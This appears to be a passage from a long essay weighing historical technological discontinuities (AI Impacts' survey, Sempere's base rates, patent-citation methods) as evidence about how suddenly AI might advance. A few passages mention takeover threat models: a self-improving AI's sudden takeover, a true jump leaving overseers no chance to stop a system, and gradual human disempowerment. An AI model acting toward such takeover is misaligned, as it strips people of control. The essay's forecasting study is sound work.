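A jump of this kind occurs when a new technology improves faster than the old one, but some other requirement keeps it out of the comparison until it is already well ahead. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, the Soviet R-7, is a purer example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that it travelled at about 10,000 knots. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so, like a thrown ball, it must start fast to go far. For the jump to be less than 100 years, the R-7 would have had to travel at under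 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. Aircraft were still so slow that the first missile able to cross the ocean was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace notes that anyone following the speeds of rockets and aircraft could plausibly have predicted this.

With aeroplanes, as with the first nuclear bomb, many small improvements led to a sudden jump in results.

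The 350 years measure the gap between aeroplanes and ships, but Alcock and Brown's lead over their nearest rivals was far smaller. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first non-stop crossing, many competitors were preparing to try for it, and another aircraft had crossed in stages a few weeks earlier. To get far ahead by crossing a threshold, an AI project would have to cross it well before anyone else, or gain enough from crossing first to hold the others back.

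### Nuclear weapons

Hanson concedes that nuclear weapons were a big innovation, and in the survey they were an extreme jump in at least one respect. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from around 0.5 to around 2. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb of 1945, had a rating of about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb.

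We can roughly reproduce the size of the jump. Going from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 is a little over eleven doublings, which would take about 5,600 years at that rate. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gets about 7,000 years. An exponential that ignores early gunpowder gives more than 3,000 years, and a straight line through the rounded figures gives about three million. The jump is enormous on any of these assumptions, but the exact number of years means very little because it depends so heavily on which trend is assumed.

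The same page compares the cost of an explosion equal to one ton of TNT. Its estimates are approximate, and the older prices are converted to 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of producing one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, average including development | $111,000 |
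| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The average cost of the early bombs is the estimated cost of the Manhattan Project, about $20 billion, divided by the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. The estimated cost of producing one more comes from an anecdote. Just before take-off, an admiral asked the pilot who was to drop Fat Man what the bomb cost, and the pilot said about $25 million (some $335 million in 2014 dollars).

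These figures give no sign that nuclear weapons were at first a cheaper way to produce explosions. But the comparison is weak. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear figures include much more, so conventional bombs may have cost considerably more than the table suggests. There is also no long series of earlier prices to extrapolate from. And cost per ton leaves out much of the bomb's military value. A single aircraft could now destroy a city, and for several years only the United States had that ability.

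Grace lists several features that might explain the jump in energy per unit of weight. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy, and the Manhattan Project presumably spent far more than earlier research on explosives had. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction. AI Impacts doubts that this threshold explains the size of the jump, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones regardless.

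Timing probably mattered too. A few years before the first bombs, most physicists thought them impossible, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that by the time scientists discovered they were possible, building them was already worth the money. The American government tried to build a bomb as soon as it realized that one was feasible, so nobody had spent decades gradually improving feeble ones.

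AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. Armies care about an explosive's energy per unit of weight, but they care more about what they get for their money. The nuclear case fits this idea but is weak evidence for it, because the cost data are so poor.

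### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Several celebrated inventions, most surprisingly penicillin, produced no robust discontinuity in the trends the researchers examined. American deaths from syphilis fell sharply around the time penicillin was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the drug it replaced, although patients found it far less unpleasant to take.

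Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 appears to have been a jump of 10 to 25 years' worth of progress in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, but the data are too unreliable for it to count as robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of over a thousand years each, perhaps only because records of earlier machines are missing. American cotton production grew about as fast before Whitney's gin as after it.

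The printing press raised the number of books produced in western Europe, but the output estimates are fifty or a hundred years apart. Estimates that far apart are often a century ahead of a fitted curve, and the jump after printing was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. The effect on the growth rate was clearer, as output went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 soon after the invention.

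Two of the trends concern AI. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in error rates, although that trend was based on two earlier years of the contest. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. They rose so smoothly that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out.

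Progress in telecommunications was also smooth, even though engineers moved from telegraph wires to optical fibre. A 2023 note on AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) warns that the page contains uncorrected errors, but says they probably don't affect this conclusion.

### Where the jumps occurred

The researchers sorted metrics by how closely they matched the purpose of the activity. A "feature", such as the size of a ship, is desirable but not the main purpose. A "performance" metric, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, comes closer to that purpose. They also separated products from more technical quantities, such as the brightness of a light source.

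| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Product features jumped about fourteen times as often as product performance, although these counts include jumps that were not robust. One reason may be that a builder can make a single feature jump by sacrificing cost and usefulness, as two of the ten events in the earlier table illustrate. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, fired shells about 42 kilometres into the air, but it carried a small payload, needed frequent new barrels, and could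 not reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

This difference favours Hanson, because an overwhelming lead would require a jump in overall ability, not just in one feature. But there were only six trends in product performance, and only three metrics were meant to capture overall value after costs. None of those three jumped, but Grace warns that they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

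AI Impacts also treats the record for crossing the Atlantic as weak evidence that jumps are rarer when people are trying hard to improve the metric itself. The record improved gradually while shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband. It advanced in bigger jumps later, when aircraft held it but fewer people seem to have pursued it for its own sake. The change from ships to aircraft could explain much of the difference.

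Jumps also tended to occur when a trend sped up. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year as researchers rapidly discovered more materials similar to the first ceramic ones. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is reliable, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow.

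Part of the pattern follows from the method, which counts any sufficiently sharp acceleration as a jump, even if no single advance stands out from those that follow. At 5.7 kelvin a year, one year brings about fourteen years of progress at the old rate, which counts as a 13-year discontinuity.

A faster trend doesn't always last, either. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

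### How much depends on the researchers' choices

A small change in the metric can greatly change the size of a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest one standing at the time. Some of the tallest old spires had been lost, so builders kept setting new records among the surviving structures, which made the second trend steeper.

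Altitude is another example. The Paris Gun was 227 years ahead of the previous trend in the altitude reached by man-made objects. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), a later addition to the survey, finds only one jump of more than ten years in the altitude reached by a person since 1800. That was Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, which was 23 years ahead of the trend.

Judging which jumps are robust is meant to remove doubtful cases, but the judgments depend partly on the researchers' opinions. For example, the history of bridge spans follows neither a straight line nor an exponential. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) lists eight jumps, five of which still appeared when the researchers informally tried other straight lines. Grace thought that only the George Washington Bridge was clearly out of line with what came before, but another researcher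 could reasonably have chosen differently.

The choice of curve matters most for ships. Fitting a linear and then an exponential trend to the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships produces eleven moderate jumps in one measure of size and six in another. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) also fits a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and none of the warships was more than ten years ahead of that curve. The researchers had no long record for all ships, so they compared the *Great Eastern* with the warships. It was about 400 years ahead of the first trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola.

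The *Great Eastern*'s jump looks small against the hyperbola partly because of an artifact. For one of the two measures, the curve reaches infinity in about 1869, eleven years after the ship's launch, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than eleven years ahead of the trend. This doesn't explain the eighteenth-century results, when that date was still far off and the hyperbola fitted better. But the hyperbola soon failed as a forecast. Nuño Sempere examined ship lengths separately in *Discontinuous Progress* and found that other ships took 41 years to overtake the *Great Eastern*, which suggests it was decades rather than centuries ahead of its time.

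Much of the data came from Wikipedia, and the researchers expected it to contain many minor errors. Grace thought more checking might change one or two of the ten events, but would be surprised if it changed more than three. The method also requires at least two earlier data points, so it cannot measure an invention that does something nobody could do before.

The choice of trends is the biggest problem with using the survey to estimate a base rate. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and many of their trends overlap. Three concern the tallest structures and share most of their early records. Three others concern speed across the Atlantic and together account for four of the ten events. AI Impacts therefore describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even that bound is uncertain, because some of the trends cover short periods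 and may have had jumps at other times. One question Grace left for future work was what a more random sample of trends would look like.

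## How often an ordinary technology sees a large jump

A survey of suspected jumps cannot show how common jumps are among all technologies. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 technologies have had a large jump, and that people asked for examples name 16 of those 20 and 34 of the other 980. Then 16 of the 50 technologies they name, or 32 percent, will have had a jump, although the true rate is 2 percent. The survey result would also be 32 percent if the true rate were 20 percent, with 200 jumps among the 1,000 technologies, and people named 160 of those 200 and 340 of the others.

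AI Impacts (2019) found at least one large, robust jump in 32 percent of the trends it studied. It acknowledges that its choice of cases was probably heavily biased towards large discontinuities. Estimating a base rate would require choosing technologies without regard to whether they had jumped.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

*Added techprior database* (Sempere 2020) lists 50 technologies taken from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. Wikipedia's editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities, so they had little reason to favour technologies that had jumped. The 50 include hearing aids, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Sempere read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous and how big any jump was.

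| Size of jump | Yes | Maybe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Small | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Any size | 19 | 13 | 32 |

The other 18 probably had no discontinuity. The twelve big discontinuities were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors (the "maybe") and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA.

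Sempere did not need a series of measurements, so he could include technologies that AI Impacts' method would have to leave out. But his verdicts depend heavily on his own judgment. He rated aviation as big because the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them, which describes the inventors rather than the performance of their aircraft. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in air speed records between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump in 1956. Sempere rated glass only as medium, although his notes describe a bottle-making machine that cut the cost of 144 bottles from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them, and suggested pooling the judgments of many people.

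### From the sample to a yearly rate

Sempere assumed that a third of the twelve big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump. That gives 4 technologies out of 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10 percent. Even if he had chosen the technologies at random and judged every case correctly, the sample is so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3 to 19 percent.

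Sempere found that an average of 1,055 years passed between the first mention of a technology and its first big jump, which suggests a chance of about 0.1 percent a year. But that average includes very long periods when hardly anyone was working on the technology. Printing jumped around 1450, and no other technology in the sample had a big jump until petroleum in about 1850. So he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The other eleven technologies had their first big jump between 13 and 163 years after that starting point. The average was 88 years, which suggests a chance of roughly 1 percent a year.

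The new starting date raised the yearly rate about tenfold. The average also covers only technologies that had a big jump, so Sempere applied the 1 percent only to technologies that will have one. For a technology about which we know nothing else, he multiplied 10 percent by 1 percent to get about 0.1 percent a year.

For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust jump from 10 to 30 percent, and the yearly rate, if there is one, from 1 to 2 percent. He said he had not made these adjustments in a principled way and that more thought might change the numbers substantially. He also noted that the estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

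One reason he gave for the increase was that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. It was ten times as large as the biggest earlier language model, which Microsoft had introduced months before. Readers objected that OpenAI had built GPT-3 to test whether a known relationship between size and performance would continue to hold, and the relationship did hold.

AI's age is also a reason to go below 10 percent, since that figure covers a technology's whole life and AI was already 64 years old in 2020. If a technology that is prone to jumps has a 1 percent chance of one each year, it has about a 53 percent chance of going 64 years without one. If AI had no large, robust jump in that time, the chance that it is prone to them falls from 10 to about 5.5 percent.

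### Broad and narrow technologies

A researcher at AI Impacts replied in the comments that the estimate of 10 percent seemed reasonable but might be too high. In Sempere's sample, 24 percent of technologies looked like strong candidates for a jump, and AI Impacts had found that 32 percent of strong candidates had a large, robust one. Multiplying the two rates gives about 8 percent.

The two projects had eight technologies in common. Sempere rated seven of them as big and one as a possible medium jump, while AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in three. Three out of seven is about 43 percent, which would make 32 percent look slightly low. But some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, contain many more separate technologies than others, such as condoms. Even if jumps are very rare in individual technologies, most broad categories might contain at least one. The rate for an individual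 technology would then be well below 10 percent.

Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to change the estimate. If the true rate were 32 percent, finding two jumps in eight cases would be about as likely as finding three. He then sorted his sample by breadth, partly by intuition, to see whether broad categories had more jumps.

| Type of technology | Number | Big | Medium | Small | None |
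|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 21 | 24% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Narrow | 29 | 24% | 10% | 28% | 38% |

Big jumps were equally common in both groups. Sempere suggested that a broad field has more places where a jump could happen, but each one moves the whole field less. For example, it is probably easier to improve candle making by 1 percent than aviation. With only five big jumps in one group and seven in the other, though, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

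The AI Impacts researcher thought AI might count as a broad category, which would make the higher rate more appropriate. But many jumps within AI would have little to do with safety. For example, a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer seems much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

### How the denominator changes the answer

All these rates depend heavily on the choice of denominator. A researcher can divide the number of jumps by the number of technologies, years or new records, or calculate what share of total progress came from jumps.

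An imaginary field that sets two new records a year and doubles its performance every year would set 20 records and improve about a thousandfold in ten years. The table applies the survey's rates for large, robust jumps, and Sempere's rates, to this field.

| Basis of the rate | Rate | Chance of a jump in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years, pooled across all trends | 0.02% a year | 0.2% |
| Years, averaged across trends | 0.1% a year | 1% |
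| Technologies, then years (Sempere, general) | 10%, then 1% a year | 1% |
| Technologies, then years (Sempere, AI) | 30%, then 2% a year | 5% |
| New records | 1.4% of records | 25% |
| Progress | 16% of logarithmic progress | 33% |

The last row assumes a size for each jump, because the share of progress that comes from jumps isn't enough to calculate their probability. If each jump multiplies performance by 16, it supplies four doublings. Jumps supply 16 percent of the ten doublings, or 1.6 on average, which is an average of 0.4 jumps. If jumps arrive independently, the chance of at least one is about 33 percent. Larger jumps would have to be rarer to supply the same share.

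The highest figure in the table is more than 150 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the difference between ancient and modern years. The survey's yearly rates include long periods when a few builders occasionally put up a taller monument, while a year in a modern research field may involve thousands of people and more experiments than an entire earlier century. If each serious attempt at an improvement has a small chance of producing a jump, a field that makes twenty times as many attempts per year should have about twenty times the yearly rate. An increase from 0.1 percent to 2 percent a year would raise the chance of a jump within ten years from 1 percent to 18 percent.

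But an advance in a fast field is rarely large when measured in years of progress. In the example, a 100-year jump would require a hundred doublings at once, so the last two rows of the table make sense only if "large" is defined another way, such as by a certain multiple of earlier performance.

A reader of Sempere's estimates illustrated this by imagining a secret American project that had been running for five years on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It had cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of 2020, which cost around $100 million each. The computing power used in the largest AI projects had been growing so fast that the secret project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. That would not count as even a moderate discontinuity, although a ten-thousandfold advantage in resources might well give the project's owner an overwhelming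 lead.

Counting records also has a weakness, because the count depends on how often people measure. If a laboratory publishes every small improvement instead of one result a year, the same jump becomes a smaller fraction of its records. Measuring the share of progress that comes from big jumps avoids this problem. A participant in a later online debate guessed that, for algorithms, big jumps supply about 10 percent of the logarithmic progress on problems people care about, not far from the survey's 16 percent. For a fast-moving field like AI, a share of progress is probably a better guide than a rate per calendar year. But the survey's 16 percent is probably too high, given how AI Impacts chose its trends.

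### Whether "continuous" means anything

One reader thought the exercise was nearly useless because, with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from, someone can make almost any development look continuous. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but the pandemic still surprised most of the world. The reader proposed asking instead whether a change was discontinuous for other large groups that had to make decisions about it. For the Aztecs, for example, the change in European ships was sudden, even if the ships had improved gradually.

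Sempere replied that he had not searched for ways to make progress look smooth. He called radar a big discontinuity because it improved so fast, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had radar, which affected German decisions. He added that if he had been explaining jumps away, the true share of technologies with big jumps would be even higher than 24 percent.

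This answers the charge against his sample, but the more general objection still has force. In a related debate, another commenter pointed out that almost nothing could refute a theory that needs only one smooth metric per technology. Even a sudden takeover by a self-improving AI would fit such a theory, because each version of the AI might be only modestly better than the one before.

Choosing the metric before looking at the data removes only some of this freedom. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* also examines the record time for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured on a logarithmic scale. Measuring hours saved makes progress look smooth, but that trend would eventually have predicted negative journey times.

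The first working example of a technology can also cause confusion, because it takes performance from zero to something, which looks like an enormous jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities) treats these first examples separately from jumps in an existing trend. Jumps in existing trends seem to be rare, but every metric that starts at zero must leave it once for there to be any progress. Sempere marked three of his twelve big discontinuities (nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR) as coming at the start of the technology.

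Even when progress is continuous, it can matter a great deal whether others have time to react. The essay *continuity assumptions* argues that if a critical ability rises steeply but continuously, people overseeing an AI can notice the rise and slow down or stop, while a true jump may give them no chance to do so. The essay also warns that continuity does not solve the problem of control, since people could gradually end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

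The useful way to judge whether a lead is overwhelming is to compare its length with the time rivals need to respond. Alcock and Brown's 350-year jump did not put them far ahead of rival aviators. But in a field where performance doubles every month, a rival six months behind has only one sixty-fourth of the leader's performance, even if neither has ever made a jump.

### Looking for discontinuities in patents

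Citations between patents offer a way to find discontinuities without relying on one person's reading. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, looked for patents that combined separate lines of research and then shaped much of what followed. They compared five measures. The most successful one is

*P* × *m* / (1 + *b* + *m*)

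where *P* is the patent's "persistence", meaning how much of its knowledge survives in later patents through direct and indirect citations. The number of main lines of research that meet at the patent is *m*, and *b* is the number of earlier patents in the same field that it cites. Dividing by a total that includes *b* keeps a patent from scoring highly just because it cites a lot of others.

To test the measures, Park and Magee simulated two unconnected networks of patents and joined them at a single influential patent. They did this 100 times for each of five network sizes, from 600 to 30,000 patents. The best measure ranked the joining patent among the top three in 96 to 99 percent of runs. They acknowledge that it did well partly because the artificial discontinuity closely matches what it was designed to detect.

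Another test of the measure used 33,575 real patents in magnetic data storage. In the late 1990s, disk drive makers adopted a much more sensitive reading head that used an effect called giant magnetoresistance. Earlier case studies had picked out three patents as the basis of this change, and the measure ranked them second, fifth and eleventh. A simple count of citations ranked one of the three first but did poorly on the other two.

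The method can be used to find important patents, but not to estimate how common discontinuities are, because every field has a highest-ranked patent, even if nothing dramatic ever happened in it. A break in knowledge also doesn't have to produce a jump in performance. The new heads roughly tripled the data that fitted on a square inch of disk, but storage density was already growing by about 35 percent a year, so the gain was only about four years of progress. The growth rate did increase noticeably in the mid-1990s.

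Park and Magee went further and wrote that no known results showed statistically reliable jumps in performance. They thought earlier examples came mostly from fields that improve quickly and have gaps in their data, where ordinary progress can look sudden. They wrote this four years before AI Impacts finished most of its survey, and gaps in the data can hardly explain the jump made by nuclear weapons. But their warning is reasonable for less extreme cases.

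### Base rates in the 2021 debate

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected it to be more gradual than Yudkowsky did. Several others joined in, and much of the argument was about what weight to give a base rate.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, started from a probability of about 5 percent that AI would have a sudden, extreme jump in impact when it reached roughly human level. He supposed, without measuring, that about one technology in twenty has had a comparable jump. To explain why such a starting point is reasonable, he imagined someone claiming that a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. The claim is unlikely because most people don't have one. Learning that Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween would make it much more likely, but Shah had seen no comparable evidence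 about AI.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought that what we already know about AI makes the general rate of large jumps in technology irrelevant. He compared relying on that rate to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it might not have the book you want because most shops don't sell books. In his view, general intelligence had already let humans take over the world, and the history of steam engines and telescopes was little evidence about whether something similar might happen again.

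Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, worried that Bensinger's reasoning would also justify too much confidence in start-ups. If he gave this kind of jump more than a 5 percent chance because it depended on unknown facts about intelligence, he did not see how to avoid doing the same for the plans of countless start-ups, which also depend on unknown facts. Most such plans achieve much less than their founders hope. Karnofsky did think there were good reasons to treat the possibility of AI taking over the world differently.

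Yudkowsky argued that gradualist reasoning often sounds plausible and then fails. By that reasoning, Apple should have been able to replace Steve Jobs with someone 90 percent as good, since it had billions of people to choose from and almost unlimited money. Yudkowsky thought it had not done so. Christiano replied that future AI has much more in common with the many technologies and AI benchmarks that improve gradually year after year. He said that anyone who expects sudden change in AI needs a forecasting method that doesn't also predict it in batteries, solar panels and microscopes.

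The researcher Carl Shulman thought ordinary data could explain Steve Jobs, since people who are exceptional in several ways are extremely rare. He wanted to use the same kind of data for AI, including records of how far ahead leading companies usually are. From this data, he expected leads of months to a few years, and often one dominant firm. He thought Hanson's picture of AI was too even, because real technology markets are usually more concentrated.

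Sempere, commenting on the debate, pointed out that his 24 percent for big discontinuities was much higher than Shah's 5 percent. Shah found 24 percent reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but his own figure was for a jump at one particular point, when AI first reaches about human level. If a field has a 24 percent chance of a big jump spread evenly over a century, the chance in any one decade is only about 2.7 percent. The jump Shah had in mind was also far larger than most of Sempere's.

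Shah then went through the twelve big cases, warning that he knew little about most of them. He accepted, or leaned towards accepting, nuclear weapons, spaceflight, printing, rockets and aluminium. He doubted most of the others, often because few people had been trying to improve the thing in question. The type of transistor Sempere had picked was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor. Another commenter cited data showing that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after that transistor was invented in 1959.

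Five of 50 is 10 percent, which matches Sempere's estimate for large, robust jumps. Shah was reviewing Sempere's own list and using a looser standard, so the match is not independent confirmation. But it suggests that about one in ten is a reasonable starting estimate for the chance that a technology sees a large jump at some time in its history. The chance at any particular moment is much lower.

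## Whether AI can be judged by other technologies

A starting estimate of one technology in ten is useful for AI only if advances in AI are roughly the same sizes as advances elsewhere. Sempere tripled the figure for AI, though without a principled method. Hanson would leave it unchanged because of his view of what intelligence is. Those who treat AI as an exception point to human evolution, the possibility that intelligence has a simple core, and AI's ability to improve itself.

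### Hanson's account of intelligence

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks brains do these tasks by combining many specialized parts, or modules, which evolution has refined. Software also combines modules, which programmers have been building up for more than seventy years. A system probably needs thousands of good modules to do well across a wide range of tasks, and it would need better versions of most of them to do much better across that range. Hanson therefore says "there's no one place to improve it". He makes the same point with his medieval smith, who cannot forge "industry" because industry is not one thing.

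Hanson doesn't think a project could escape this by specializing in innovation itself, because to be much better at learning in general, it would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He adds that in his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another.

Large language models count against the strongest version of this account, because training one network improves its translation, programming and mathematics together. But this training takes a great deal of computing power, which fits another of Hanson's claims, that better hardware drives most progress in software. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI credited 60 to 95 percent of the gains in language models to more computing power and training data, and 5 to 40 percent to new algorithms. Even if the share from algorithms was 40 percent, a single algorithm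 that accounted for half of all algorithmic progress would have produced only a fifth of the total gains.

### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only humans build cities and rockets. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) points out that human brains look mostly like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, too few for evolution to build much complicated new machinery. A gene that helps only in combination with another gene gives little advantage until the other is common, so complex designs have to evolve one step after another.

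Yudkowsky concludes that large gains in ability did not require ever more evolutionary effort. If each gain had been much harder than the last, he argues, other species would have had time to nearly catch up. One species dominates in thinking, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species has far better poison than all the others.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for surviving and getting on with others in the short term, not for the things humans now do so well. Humans may not have been disproportionately better than earlier hominids at what it selected for. Engineers who aimed directly at human-like achievements would probably have built something human-like but somewhat worse along the way. AI developers do aim at such achievements, so they are less likely to leap past the whole human range by accident.

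Much of the human advantage may also come from language and culture. Hanson thinks the crucial difference from other primates is that humans can pass innovations on to one another. If so, a small biological change would have had enormous effects by letting people accumulate small discoveries over a long time. Language models already learn from what people have written down, so AI may have no similar threshold left to cross. But AI could share knowledge much better than people do. Yudkowsky notes that every human scientist needs years of schooling and has to communicate through speech and writing, whereas a trained AI can be copied.

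If brain size explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, adding hardware to an AI might bring a similar leap. AI Impacts doubts this would be sudden, because developers who saw outsized gains from more hardware would already be using a lot of it. One AI safety researcher roughly estimated that each tenfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human ability. By the same rough estimate, making a human brain ten times as large might add about four standard deviations. If AI began to gain four to six per tenfold increase in effective compute, it could pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks, which the researcher considered plausible but unlikely.

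Human evolution shows that a small change in design can have huge results. It is poor evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case, and any species able to discuss the question would have such a case in its own past.

### One simple algorithm

If intelligence depends on one simple method, somebody could discover most of that method in a single step. AI Impacts collected several reasons to suspect that such a method exists. Human intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and the thinking needed for Go might be most of what other intellectual work needs. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be the method. In that case, the discovery has already been made and further progress would come mainly from adding hardware, which would normally make it steady.

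AI Impacts wasn't persuaded, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. It would change its mind if it saw both strong reasons to think intelligence is simpler than other inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

The history of language models gives the argument some support. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer in 2017 and 2018 made a huge difference. Developers made another change in 2022, when they realized they had been dividing computing power badly between model size and the amount of training text. In a more recent analysis, Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes like these, and that better data may account for most of the other progress in software. It also warns that some estimates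 of software progress could be wrong by a factor of nearly ten.

Hanson's account would lead us to expect more than a handful of changes. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power, so much of the benefit arrived gradually as developers built larger models. In that respect the Transformer resembles Mokyr's macro-inventions. Google's researchers also published it, so every other laboratory could use it.

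### A new kind of AI

The record of language models may be a poor guide to future AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that language models will not develop into superintelligence and that a different kind of AI will. He still takes seriously the old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance instead think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

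The researcher who estimated the gains from effective compute also replied to Byrnes, putting the chance of the small-team scenario at about 3 percent. The researcher defined that scenario as a team with fewer than 32 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, whose system becomes superintelligent in under two weeks. The estimate applies only if no better-funded group has built powerful AI first and others are not deliberately holding back. The researcher argued that new technologies usually work badly before they work well, and that whoever first builds a powerful AI will probably use a lot of computing power.

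The reply also counted the enormous investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress. People who expect gradual progress predicted that investors would put a lot of money into early systems, while the sudden view did not imply this. The researcher thought this evidence favoured the gradual view by about two to one. That would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 50 to 33 percent, but only from 90 to 82 percent, so someone who began with strong reasons to expect one could reasonably still expect it.

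The researcher thought a less extreme jump was more likely, and gave a 10 percent chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress, or roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. The researcher put the chance of such an advance at any point before AI becomes vastly superhuman at about 20 percent. These are personal judgments, but they show that someone can reject Byrnes's scenario and still expect AI progress to be fairly lumpy.

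Another participant in the discussion expected a new kind of AI to improve gradually but become useful suddenly. While an AI still makes occasional serious mistakes, people have to check its work, and the cost of checking limits the savings. Once the AI is reliable enough to leave unchecked, that cost disappears almost immediately.

AI Impacts argues that when a technology becomes far more useful past some threshold, its value for money may still barely change. If guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Customers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would barely change. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. An army that paid a hundred times as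 much for its guns would also still have the better guns, so the argument is less reassuring about power than about profit.

### What one striking case can show

When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program, as evidence that AI can leap ahead, Hanson replied with his comparison to earthquakes. That reply works only if the record already contains many large advances.

Suppose the Hill estimator gives a tail index of 1.5 for the cases measured so far, and a new advance then turns out to be a thousand times the size at which the tail begins.

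| Cases already in the tail | Index before | After one huge advance | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.5 | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 0.81 |

Hanson is right if there are 400 cases, because the estimate then hardly changes. With only 20, a single case lowers it to nearly 1 and a second lowers it below 1. When the estimate is below 1, the largest advance always accounts for a substantial share of the total.

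AI is much closer to the second row, because nobody has measured hundreds of its largest advances. Hanson could use the longer record of other technologies only by assuming that AI resembles them, which is the point in dispute. Even in that record, estimates of the index for financial returns range from well below 1 to above 1.

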